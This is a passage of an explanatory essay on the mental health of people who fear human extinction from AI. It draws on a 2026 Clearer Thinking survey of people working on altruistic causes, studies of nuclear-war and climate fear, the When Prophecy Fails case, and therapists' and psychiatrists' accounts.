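Many people who say that the world may end still go to work as usual, perhaps because they don't really believe it. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), an essay on an Oxford University ethics blog, takes this view of an Ipsos poll from May 2012, in which one in seven people around the world said that the end was near. Some expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Few seem to have visited their loved ones to say goodbye or taken out large loans they never expected to repay. The essay suggests that some people enjoy such predictions more than they fear them, and contrasts these people with climate scientists, who behave as though they mean what they say.

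The essay is probably right about some people. Saying "yes" to a pollster has no consequences, and it can be a way of saying that the world is in a bad state. However, the essay assumes that few people lost sleep over the Mayan prophecy, and their borrowing habits are weak evidence for that. Ordinary behaviour also doesn't show that a belief is insincere. A woman who sees a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires still has an 80% chance of needing a pension, so she should probably keep paying into it.

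People can also sincerely believe something and rarely think about it. Nearly everyone accepts that they will die, but Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that when his team studied the general population, some people thought about death about five times a day, while others went more than a year without thinking about it. People who fear extinction from AI can presumably differ in the same way. Their mental health may depend on how often the thought comes up and whether they can then stop thinking about it.

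StudyFinds points out that Billet's questionnaire measures what people believe when asked, not how often the belief comes to mind. The YouGov question has the same limitation because it was about likelihood.

The number of people with extinction worry could therefore be large even if they are a small share of those who call extinction likely. In the United States, 53% of the roughly 265 million adults is about 140 million people. If one in fifty of them worried about extinction repeatedly, that would be nearly three million. This rate is hypothetical, but even one ten times lower would give far more people than work in AI safety. Most people with extinction worry may have no contact with the existential-risk community, so a meetup for AI safety researchers would not reach them.

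### The 2026 survey by Greenberg's team

A 2026 survey by Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking is the most detailed recent source on how people in the field are coping. Greenberg discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that summer. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, gives the sample as about 80 people. Some questions were optional and some people stopped partway through, so each question got between about 60 and 110 answers. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

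Clearer Thinking advertised the survey on the EA Forum to anyone who worked, or had once worked, on problems such as existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological or nuclear safety. The respondents did not all work on AI, and the published figures combine them all. For example, an animal campaigner who feels guilty about taking a holiday while factory farms are running would count towards the same figure for guilt as an AI researcher.

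Respondents chose from a list the psychological challenges they had faced in their work:

| Challenge | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
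| Fear of death, for themselves or others | 22% |

The median respondent chose six challenges, 52% said that their difficulties hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

The five most common problems could occur in almost any demanding job. Fear of death, the closest item to extinction worry, came last. This is some evidence, though not strong, that ordinary strain is more widespread than dread among these people. Someone who lies awake thinking about extinction might well have chosen "anxiety or worry" instead, and the item on fear of death covered death from any cause.

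The list probably affected the answers. When the survey let people describe their challenges in their own words, only about 9% explicitly mentioned fear of death, compared with 22% who chose it from the list. About 13% mentioned loneliness or relationship problems, while roughly 30% had chosen each from the list. People may recognise a problem on a list that they wouldn't have thought to mention, or they may choose one that bothers them only slightly. The unprompted figures are probably a better guide to what people see as their main problems.

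Respondents also rated how much the work had harmed their mental health, on a scale that started at zero. A couple of them complained that they couldn't report an improvement. Some people do find that acting on a problem eases their fear, so a survey that measures only harm will make the work look worse for mental health than it is overall.

Greenberg also said that "very few" respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, but he gave no percentage. The team assessed this with two questionnaires, which neither he nor Rodriguez named. Rodriguez was surprised that so many people had thought about leaving while so few seemed to be ill. Greenberg replied that a person can struggle a lot without having either disorder.

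This makes sense given what the questions measure. A researcher who worries about work on Sunday evenings could choose "anxiety or worry" and still score 4 on the GAD-7. But a sample this small can't rule out a substantial rate of illness. If three of 60 people had reached the cut-off on a questionnaire, the true rate among people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. People who are seriously depressed may also be less likely to fill in a survey.

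The survey also asked what had helped. People who had tried therapy, medication, or talking to friends or family were especially likely to name it as what had helped most. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because some of these people would have recovered anyway, and those who gave up on therapy early may have forgotten it when they answered.

### How precise the percentages are

With about 80 respondents, chance alone could move any of these percentages quite a lot. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For the 54% who reported anxiety or worry, that gives:

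1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 80) ≈ 0.11

With 80 respondents, the margin of error on the 54% figure for anxiety is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 65%. If only 60 people answered that question, the margin would be nearly 13 points, and with 110 it would be about 9. The order of the middle items in the table therefore doesn't mean much. The gap between imposter syndrome at 60% and anxiety at 54%, for example, is about five people out of 80.

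The formula assumes a random sample, but these respondents chose to take part after seeing a notice for a survey about "psychological challenges". Suppose that 1,000 people saw the notice and 300 of them were anxious about their work. If 43 of the anxious people replied, along with 37 of the other 700, 54% of the 80 respondents would be anxious. The true figure would be 30%, well outside the margin of error. A survey of 8,000 people recruited in the same way would have a much smaller margin of error but could be just as wrong.

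Self-selection could also hide some distress. The most exhausted people may not have had the energy to reply, and people who left the field because they couldn't bear it have less reason to read the EA Forum. Former workers were allowed to take part, but the published results don't include the number who did. But people with worse problems may have been more likely to reply, which would exaggerate distress, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

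### Whether AI safety workers are worse off than young academics

An EA Forum post later cited the results as evidence that mental health in AI safety was a big problem. One commenter questioned whether the rates were unusual. The commenter had used GPT to help collect figures on PhD students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD), who are also ambitious young people in competitive jobs with weak boundaries. Many of the figures looked similar.

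| Greenberg's survey | Figure for academics | Why they are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% of PhD students in a 2019 survey by the journal *Nature* ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns | Ranking a concern is different from reporting a problem |
| 60% had imposter syndrome | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students often had imposter thoughts | The Australian figure counts only frequent thoughts |
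| 54% had anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant anxiety symptoms, in a meta-analysis | Much ordinary worry falls below a clinical threshold |
| 29% had hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression, in the same meta-analysis | Hopelessness alone was enough in Greenberg's survey |
| 32% had loneliness or isolation | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely or very severely lonely | The Berlin figure counts only severe loneliness, and dates from the COVID-19 pandemic |
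| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs in another *Nature* survey had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns | Greenberg's figure includes people who only thought of working less |

The meta-analysis on PhD students combined nine studies, with 15,626 students, to get its anxiety figure. The commenter also quoted higher rates from elsewhere: 39.3% for symptoms of anxiety disorders and 26.5% for symptoms of depressive disorders.

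The commenter accepted that confronting extinction probably causes some of the distress. But long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers could also explain it, and people in the field have a motive to prefer the first explanation because it is more flattering. If ordinary working conditions cause much of the distress, organisations could try remedies that universities have already tested.

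Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Academia is notorious for low pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is fairly well funded. If people in AI safety are just as anxious and lonely without those pressures, something else must be affecting them, and the subject of their work is an obvious candidate. The commenter also doubted that AI safety could learn much from academia, since academics have known about their own mental health crisis for decades without solving it.

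The first commenter replied that many AI safety careers are insecure. One estimate, probably an undercount, is that about 1,100 people worked full-time in 2025 at organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. Among 647 former fellows of nine programmes, 21.5% had done more than one such fellowship. MATS, a leading programme, followed up 18 fellows five months after they finished an extended stay. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Some fellowships pay well, but a postdoc's contract usually lasts years rather than months.

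The reply considerably weakens the second commenter's argument, because AI safety seems to share some of the pressures that make academic life hard. But it doesn't show that fear of extinction adds little to distress, since two groups can have similar rates of distress for different reasons. The rates in the table also measure different things, so they can't show which group is worse off.

People working on different causes answered the same questionnaire in Greenberg's survey, so his team could compare AI safety workers with people in global health, whose work is equally serious but gives them no reason to expect their own deaths. The comparison would show little because there were so few respondents. Even with 40 people in each group, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

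### Whether community surveys link P(doom) to mood

Surveys of effective altruists have included questions about mental health since at least 2018, but none of the main ones seems to have compared people's P(doom) with their mood. The closest result comes from the large 2022 EA Survey. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by community health staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that most respondents thought their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. A quick analysis found no significant difference between longtermists, who prioritize the long-run future and often extinction prevention, and people who focus on nearer-term problems such as global poverty.

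The fact that longtermists did not report worse effects is only weak evidence that expecting extinction doesn't make most people miserable, because being a longtermist is a poor stand-in for a high P(doom). Someone may work on extinction because even a 1% risk would be terrible, and still expect to live to 90. The survey also asked how the community had affected people, not how they felt, so a longtermist who was frightened of AI could accurately say that their friends in effective altruism had helped. The staff acknowledged that people who left after bad experiences were under-represented, and that things might have changed since 2022 as concern about existential risk grew.

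Earlier surveys are even less informative. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* used answers from 303 effective altruists and warned readers not to take its estimates at face value because they were so noisy. *2021 EA mental health survey results* used 352 responses and found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems. It was designed to learn about members who were already struggling, so it can't show how many members struggle.

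Surveys of P(doom), by contrast, leave out how respondents feel. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers asked about timelines and how to spend resources, but not about how respondents felt.

The gap would be easy to fill. Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, designed a 15-minute community survey on mental health and productivity to help plan its 2026 programmes, and promised to publish the results. A similar survey could add three questions: what the person's P(doom) is, when they expect the catastrophe, and on how many of the past 14 days they found it hard to stop thinking about it. The third question would probably be the most useful, because it would distinguish people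 who struggle to stop thinking about the catastrophe from those who only expect it.

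## Studies of people who feared nuclear war, climate change or a dated end of the world

Hardly any studies have measured P(doom) and mood in the same people, so the next best evidence comes from people who feared a different catastrophe. During the Cold War, many teenagers were afraid of nuclear war. Many young people now tell researchers that climate change makes them think humanity is doomed. Occasionally, a religious group becomes convinced that the world will end on a particular day. Like people who fear extinction from AI, and unlike people who fear flying or cancer, these groups feared a disaster that would reach nearly everyone and that they could do little to prevent.

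These fears all differ somewhat from the fear of AI. Nuclear missiles already existed when people feared them, and climate change is already making heatwaves worse, but an AI system that could kill everyone doesn't exist yet. Some religious groups that expect the world to end also expect someone to rescue them. Most of the research on these fears covers people under 25, while most people in Greenberg's survey were older.

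### Fear of nuclear war

In the weeks before the Persian Gulf War began in January 1991, 1,518 students at ten Finnish high schools answered questions in class, including one on how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004), in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, reported how some of these students were doing in 1995.

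Of those who answered the first questionnaire, 47% agreed to the follow-up, and 92% of that group replied in 1995. The researchers left out 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier, because they wanted to count new problems. This left 626 people, 400 of them women, whose average age at the start was nearly 17. The second questionnaire had 36 items on topics such as recent strain, depression, sleeplessness from anxiety and trouble coping. The researchers treated a score of 5 or more as a sign of a common mental disorder.

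| Fear of nuclear war at the start | People | Scored 5 or more in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 (0.88–2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 (1.26–3.21) |

Among people who feared nuclear war at least weekly, 59 had a high score and 82 did not, so the odds of a high score were 59 to 82, or 0.72. Among those who never feared it, the odds were 63 to 199, or 0.32. The odds ratio is therefore 2.27. In the first group 42% had a high score, compared with 24% in the second, so the risk was about 1.7 times as high, not 2.27 times.

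The students who were often afraid may have differed from the others in ways that would have made them unwell anyway. The researchers therefore tested many other possible influences, including sex, social class, self-esteem, recent life events and a general tendency to low mood. Apart from fear of nuclear war, only trait anxiety (a general tendency to feel anxious) and a habit of handling distress in immature ways, such as denial or acting out, clearly mattered. Adjusting for both lowered the odds ratio only from 2.27 to 2.01, so they explain little of the link. But trait anxiety was a stronger predictor than fear of nuclear war, with an adjusted odds ratio of 4.48 for the most anxious students compared with the least anxious.

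The researchers recorded the fear years before the outcome, but this doesn't show that the fear caused it. The students didn't take the 36-item questionnaire in 1990, so some may already have been unwell without seeking help. The Soviet Union had collapsed by 1995, and most of these young people had presumably stopped thinking much about nuclear war. If the fear itself had been making them ill, you might expect them to have recovered. Frequent fear seems more likely to have been an early sign of a wider vulnerability, though a frightened adolescence could also have lasting effects. Poikolainen and colleagues thought either explanation was possible.

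Researchers in the 1980s disagreed about whether such fear was a bad sign. Poikolainen and colleagues cite several cross-sectional studies in which young people who feared nuclear war were more distressed than others. By their account, the psychologist Barbara Tizard argued in a 1989 article that worry about nuclear war goes with some positive aspects of mental health. Both could be true, because a question about whether teenagers worry may pick out those who follow the news and discuss politics, many of whom are doing well, while a question about how often they felt afraid in the past month is more likely to pick out those who can't put the thought aside. In the Finnish study, students who were afraid less than once a week had no clearly higher risk than those who were never afraid.

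Fear of nuclear war returned in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 German adults about three weeks later, using the PHQ-9 depression and GAD-7 anxiety questionnaires. Greater fear of nuclear war was associated with higher odds of probable depression (odds ratio 1.22), as was greater fear of a conventional war (1.25). If the prospect of annihilation were especially harmful, fear of nuclear war should have had the stronger association. This is weak evidence, because many people probably feared both.

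Nearly half of the Czech university students in *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022* were concerned about a nuclear accident, and nearly a quarter had begun to prepare for one, for example by stockpiling food or looking for the nearest bomb shelter. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found that students who were more afraid of nuclear war scored higher for depression (PHQ-9) and anxiety (GAD-7) and followed news of the war slightly more often. Both surveys were cross-sectional, so depressed people may simply have found the war more frightening.

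### Fear of climate change

*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of climate fear, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, with 1,000 from each. A polling company recruited them without revealing the topic in advance, so people who were upset about the climate had no special reason to take part, unlike distressed people who saw the notice for Greenberg's survey.

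In the survey, 59% said they were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. More than half (56%) said climate change made them think "humanity is doomed", the survey item closest to a high P(doom). That share ranged from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India. The survey also found that 39% were hesitant to have children.

These figures probably make young people look worse off than they were. For most of the questions about feelings and beliefs, participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say", so someone who had felt briefly sad counted the same as someone who felt very sad every day. Worry was also only weakly related to trouble in daily life, with a correlation of 0.22, which means the two measures shared about 5% of their variation. Hickman and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't measured mental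 health, so they couldn't tell whether climate anxiety was affecting it. The campaign group Avaaz funded the study but had no role in the analysis.

Estimates of how common climate anxiety is depend heavily on the question asked. *Scoping review* (Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz, 2026) covers 51 studies of people under 25, with estimates ranging from 18% to 90%. The highest came from 200 Brazilian students who were asked whether they worried about climate change. But in a survey of more than 45,000 Canadian high school students, only 9% said that anxiety about the climate disturbed their sleep at least sometimes. Most of the worried young people in these surveys are probably functioning normally.

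Climate worry changes in different ways as people grow up. The scoping review includes an Australian study that surveyed several thousand children four times between the ages of about 10 and 19. It found that 13% were very worried throughout and 24% became more worried. The persistently worried group had more depressive symptoms at 18 or 19 than most other groups, but the group whose worry had risen did not. Both groups followed news and politics more than the rest. So teenagers who become worried about the climate as they learn more about it won't necessarily become depressed. In a Finnish study of younger adolescents, many moved between patterns of distress and denial within about a year.

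#### Whether climate fear leads to later illness

*Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) is the most careful recent test. It used a long-running British study that has followed people born around Bristol in the early 1990s. Participants reported how concerned they were about climate change when they were about 30, then answered questionnaires on wellbeing, depression and anxiety, including the GAD-7, one to two years later. The researchers fixed their analysis before seeing the mental health results, so they couldn't choose whichever method gave the most striking answer.

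Average GAD-7 scores differed very little, at 5.8 among people with little or no concern, 5.4 among the somewhat concerned and 6.0 among the very concerned. After the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health, personality, income and other factors, concern had almost no link with later anxiety, depression or wellbeing. It also made little difference whether people took individual action, such as flying less, or believed that such action helped.

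The study could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation (1.3 points on the GAD-7) or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect. Only about 420 of the 5,146 participants had complete data, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. The bigger limitation is that they measured concern rather than fear. A person can be very concerned about the climate and still sleep well, just as a person can have a high P(doom) without extinction worry. The study is therefore good evidence that taking a global threat seriously does little harm on average, but much weaker evidence about people who are frightened of one.

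Other cohort studies have found small effects. Major-Smith and colleagues describe a study of 11 European countries in which climate worry was weakly linked to anxiety but had little link to depression or disturbed sleep. There was little sign of any link in the United Kingdom. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites a New Zealand study in which greater concern predicted a rise in psychological distress over the following year. Climate concern may therefore make some people a little more anxious, but the evidence that it leads to depression is weak.

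#### Whether climate anxiety is mostly general anxiety

People with high scores for climate anxiety tend to be more depressed. *The psychosocial impact of climate change*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combined six studies and found an average correlation of 0.37 with depressive symptoms. Results varied widely between the studies, so the average may not apply to any particular group. *Prevalence of climate anxiety and its association with mental health*, a survey of about 1,000 adults in Iraq, found similar correlations of 0.38 with depression (PHQ-9) and 0.36 with general anxiety (GAD-7).

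Part of this link may come from how researchers measure climate anxiety. Some questionnaires ask whether thinking about the climate makes it hard to sleep or concentrate, and depression and anxiety questionnaires also ask about sleep and concentration. A person who sleeps badly for any reason could score high on both.

There is also evidence that general anxiety often comes first. *Association of youth climate worry with current and past mental health symptoms* (Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues, 2023) used data from a Canadian study that had followed 1,325 people from birth. According to the scoping review, those who had been more anxious as teenagers were more worried about the climate at 23. In a Brazilian cohort, 18-year-olds had more climate anxiety if their mothers had been depressed after their birth. The teenagers' climate views can't have caused that depression, but inherited temperament,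 poverty or a hard childhood could explain the link.

Much climate distress may be part of a general tendency to worry. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (2026) links it to chronic worry about many subjects. Once the analysis adjusted for this general worry, young people with more symptoms of panic and social anxiety had slightly less climate distress, perhaps because those symptoms left them less attention for the climate.

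People who study the threat for a living are a closer match for AI safety workers. In *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, a small exploratory study of Chilean academics who work on climate change, climate anxiety and general anxiety had a correlation of 0.47, so they shared about 22% of their variance. Measurement error may make the overlap look smaller than it is, but someone could still be very anxious about the climate and not about much else.

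### Predictions with a date

Nuclear war and climate change have no fixed date, but a few groups have named the day the world would end. The most famous of them expected a flood on 21 December 1954. The group's leader, Dorothy Martin, was a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials had sent her messages saying that flying saucers would rescue believers before the flood.

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when no saucers came, Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, committed members who had each other's support kept their faith and began to seek converts, which they had scarcely done before. The study helped launch the theory of cognitive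 dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and change their beliefs or actions to relieve it.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, some of which an archive had recently unsealed. He concluded that its central claims were false and that the researchers knew it. The group had been recruiting eagerly for months before the date. Members once pressed five visiting boys to accept that they would be among only 144,000 people saved. The group broke up soon after the date, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically. None of the 24 books of her later teachings that Kelly examined defends the prophecy.

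The researchers also interfered a great deal. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, and she wept. He then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and began writing the message about God's mercy, which the book treats as the group's own response.

Kelly has strong evidence on the recruiting and the interference, but weaker evidence that belief ended quickly. He found no record that Martin's chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, ever formally recanted. Charles suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds much like the rationalisation Festinger's theory predicts. Martin and the Laugheads all went on believing in messages from space. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, a 2025 post on the blog SocraticGadfly, quotes a report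 by the news site The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly's arguments completely overturn the older work.

People in the existential-risk community have discussed this case before. *debunking when prophecy fails*, a LessWrong post, points out that Yudkowsky relied on the book in an essay called "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". He argued that moderate members leave after a failure, so those who remain become more extreme. The doubters in Martin's group did leave first, but the group soon broke up rather than becoming more extreme.

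#### How members felt afterwards

The notes describe the members' feelings in a few places. On Christmas Day an observer found them leaderless, waiting for a sign and trying to keep up each other's spirits while local children shouted "Blast off" outside. A young follower said the younger people felt let down because they had wanted action and nothing had happened. Some of the worst harm came from losses the belief had already caused. Charles Laughead had lost his job at Michigan State University for pressing his beliefs on others, shortly before the predicted date. Relatives questioned his sanity, and a court took custody of the couple's youngest daughter.

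These observations are weak evidence about wellbeing, because nobody measured the members' mood and Riecken provoked some of the distress himself. Kelly also summarises later research on other groups. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied Pentecostals who had expected a catastrophe and did not find the lasting conviction and new recruiting that Festinger's theory predicted. Robert Balch and colleagues found that a Baha'i group lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after its predicted date passed. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions made them less successful or less active at winning converts. As Kelly describes them, these studies don't show whether lost enthusiasm meant low mood or a return to ordinary life.

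Some scholars of religion still think that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are much easier to find and study than those that have dissolved, so the published cases probably overstate how often groups survive. Any study of how members feel has the same problem, because the members still available for interviews may be those who coped best or those who found it hardest to leave.

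### What carries over to people who fear AI

How far each comparison applies depends on how soon people expect the disaster, whether others accept their fear, how much control they feel they have, and whether they can already see the harm.

| | Nuclear war | Climate change | A dated prophecy | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | Could begin any day and kill within hours | Worsens over decades | A known day, sometimes only months away | Within a few years, within decades or never, depending on whom you ask |
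| Social acceptance | Widely shared during the Cold War | Widely shared among young people, though many feel dismissed | Outsiders mock it | Common in polls, but some prominent people dismiss it |
| Sense of control | Very little for most people | Some, through politics and personal choices | None over the event, but believers may expect rescue | Very little for most people, more for those who work or campaign on it |
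| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Heatwaves, floods and fires | None | Some harm from today's AI, but nothing close to extinction |

People who expect AI to kill everyone within a few years fear a more immediate threat than people who fear climate change. Like people who feared nuclear war, they can imagine dying before middle age. But each year without a nuclear war gave people some reason to think leaders would keep avoiding one, whereas each year without an AI catastrophe usually brings more capable AI. Nuclear fear was common among teenagers and tended to fade as they grew up. Fear of extinction from AI may not fade in the same way if the news keeps getting more alarming.

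Extinction worry is probably harder to bear than climate fear, at least outside the existential-risk community, because it is less socially accepted. Even in Hickman's survey, 48% of those who talked about climate change said other people had ignored or dismissed them. A student who tells her parents that AI may kill everyone is likely to face more dismissal, because most parents have heard about climate change for decades and may have heard of extinction from AI only this year. On LessWrong she would find many people who agree with her, though their agreement could keep her attention on the threat.

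The evidence on control is limited. In the British study, people who took individual action on climate change were no better protected from the effects of concern than those who did not. But flying less contributes little to solving a huge problem, and someone who does alignment research all day may feel differently about their own influence. Some climate research suggests that campaigning with other people may help more than acting alone.

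AI differs most from climate change in how little visible harm it has done. The scoping review includes a survey of 1,200 Bangladeshi adolescents after the 2023 flood season. In Barisal, which floods badly, 98% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, compared with 67% in the capital, Dhaka. The shares who thought humanity was doomed were much closer, at 93% and 87%. Barisal is also poorer, so the floods may not explain the whole difference. Still, the survey suggests that believing in doom affects daily life more when people can see the damage from their homes. Most people who fear AI have seen no such damage, which may be one reason many of them live normally with a high P(doom).

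How often people feel afraid is a better indicator of their mental health than what they believe, and this is the finding most likely to apply to fear of AI. Weekly fear of nuclear war predicted later problems, but occasional fear didn't clearly do so. Concern about the climate predicted almost nothing in the British study, while climate anxiety is associated with depression in many surveys. A friend or doctor could therefore learn more by asking how often someone has been frightened of AI in the past month than by asking how likely they think extinction is. If the answer is every week or more, asking about other worries could also be useful, since the fear of AI may be the most noticeable part of a wider anxiety. No one has tested this in people who fear AI, and the nuclear result comes from a single cohort of Finnish teenagers.

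Dated prophecies are the poorest match for fear of AI. People who fear AI usually give a range of years rather than a day, so no single day will prove them wrong, and even Valentine's proposed review in 2028 depends on a judgement about how things have gone. When a date does pass without disaster, they have reason to be relieved, as Kokotajlo was when his forecast moved later. But someone who drops out of university, spends their savings or decides against having children because they expect to be dead by 2030 will have to live with that decision if they are wrong, much as the Laugheads had to live with the loss of Charles's job.

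## What therapists report and what treatment trials show when the threat may be real

No published trial seems to have tested a treatment for worry about extinction. The nearest evidence comes from therapists who see people from the existential-risk community, and from trials with cancer patients, many of whom had good reason to fear dying.

### What therapists and their clients describe

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has described six clients on the EA Forum, changing details to keep them anonymous. Only one, "Bella", clearly worries about extinction. She is an anxious person who recently learned that nobody knows how to align a very capable AI. She feels she can do nothing about it, and she can't tell whether she has one year left or five.

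The other five have problems that outsiders might not expect. Alex, an engineer at a company trying to slow ageing, decides that AI will soon either kill everyone or cure ageing without his help. He quits his job and wonders whether to bother investing, exercising or flossing. Chang studies how AI systems work inside, and AI safety has become his whole identity. He constantly checks what people in the field are posting, but lives far from the cities where they gather and has nobody nearby to talk to about it. Dmitry, an undergraduate, works harder than ever, burns out, and then gets depressed because he can't work. Ezra applies to several AI safety organisations, all of them reject him, and he takes an ordinary job that makes him sad. Francesca, an academic, finds the arguments for extinction risk solid, but some eminent scientists think people who accept them are weird, and she has begun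 to doubt her judgement.

A therapist who assumed that all six were afraid of dying would misjudge most of them. Ezra's main problem is a crowded job market, and Dmitry mostly needs rest.

Rodriguez, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, spoke to a couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on existential risks, and they described a rough sequence. Many clients feel a high when they first take the risks seriously, because they have found something important to do. Rodriguez remembered feeling this herself, and compared the ideas to good science fiction. Some clients then enter a constant, low-grade state of emergency, compulsively watching the news and feeling unable to slow down. After longer in the field, the stress can turn into burnout, often in cycles of all-out work and collapse. One respondent to Greenberg's survey had "swung between being frantic and anxious" and being too burnt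 out to do much. Losing weeks to a collapse presumably makes the work feel even more urgent afterward. Some people eventually conclude that nothing they do matters.

Rodriguez also said she felt guilty about resting. Reminding herself that humans have limits helped, but not enough. When she looked at the guilt more closely, she found that she wanted to reduce the risks but also wanted people to admire her for working hard. She had also half believed that she was one of the few people who could make a difference. Greenberg said he used to ruin his weekends by worrying, but has found tools that make worrying much less of a problem.

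Bella's therapist treated her fear as irrational, which made her more anxious and left her feeling that even a professional couldn't understand her.

These accounts can't show how common such problems are or which treatments work. Therapists see only people who seek help, and a therapist known for treating AI safety workers will see many who are struggling. The six cases are also short sketches, written to illustrate particular patterns.

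By autumn 2026, therapists elsewhere were reporting fear of AI too. Candice Thompson, the Silicon Valley therapist for whom the subject had become routine, told Coleman she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Her clients outside the technology industry were also affected. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, called the feeling "techistential dread", meaning a dizzy uncertainty about whether the next advance will help people or hurt them. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. Both descriptions cover more than a fear of extinction. The survey figure comes from Thriveworks, which sells therapy and so benefits if people think they need it. Its therapists recommend keeping a journal, challenging negative thoughts and focusing on human experiences.

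### Telling concern from illness

Jo, the South Korean psychiatrist whose review of AI anxiety came out in August 2026, does not consider it a diagnosis. In Jo's view it is a source of stress that can bring on or worsen anxiety, depression or obsessive-compulsive symptoms, especially in people who are already vulnerable. The review's five categories are:

- fear of being unable to learn and keep up with AI
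- fear of losing a job or role to it
- distrust of AI systems that monitor people or make decisions nobody can explain
- unease about machines that seem human
- fear of a catastrophe that threatens human survival.

A patient may have several of these at once, and one can lead to another. If software rejects someone's job application and she can't question the decision, she might start to fear what AI will do to society.

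Jo advises clinicians to ask what exactly the patient fears, what they do about it and what harm the fear is doing, which might include lost sleep, failing grades, isolation or suicidal thoughts. Clinicians should also find out whether the patient repeatedly searches for AI news, or turns to a chatbot for reassurance instead of to other people. Jo also recommends the GAD-7 and PHQ-9. The clinician then has to judge whether the fear is a reasonable response to a real risk, has become excessive and persistent, or rests on beliefs that have lost contact with reality.

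Suppose three people tell a psychiatrist that AI will probably kill everyone by 2035. The first, a policy analyst, can explain which forecasts persuaded her and what would change her mind, and she sleeps and works normally, so she doesn't need treatment. The second, a student, cites the same forecasts, but he has slept badly for months and stopped going to lectures, so he may well have an anxiety disorder or depression. The third is certain that a chatbot has chosen him personally to prevent the disaster, and he takes every objection as proof that the person objecting works for the AI. He needs urgent psychiatric care. All three make the same prediction, so the psychiatrist has to consider how each person reasons about it and what problems come with it.

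Jo's suggestions for treatment suit the fear of losing a job better than the fear of extinction. A patient who thinks that AI will completely replace them can learn to think that it may automate some tasks while their judgement still matters. There is no equally comforting substitute for the thought that AI may kill everyone. Jo also suggests that patients who avoid AI try using it for simple tasks, such as summarising a document, though a safety researcher probably already does this every day. According to the review, people who understand AI better tend to be less anxious about it, but a lack of understanding does not explain why Hinton and Bengio are worried. Jo acknowledges that very few studies have tested any treatment for AI anxiety.

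### Why weighing the evidence often fails

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) treats anxiety by changing the thoughts and habits that keep it going. One standard exercise is to examine the evidence for a frightening thought. Greenberg's example is a person who worries because a friend hasn't texted back, perhaps thinking that the friend no longer likes them. After listing the evidence for and against that thought, they often realise that the friend is probably just busy.

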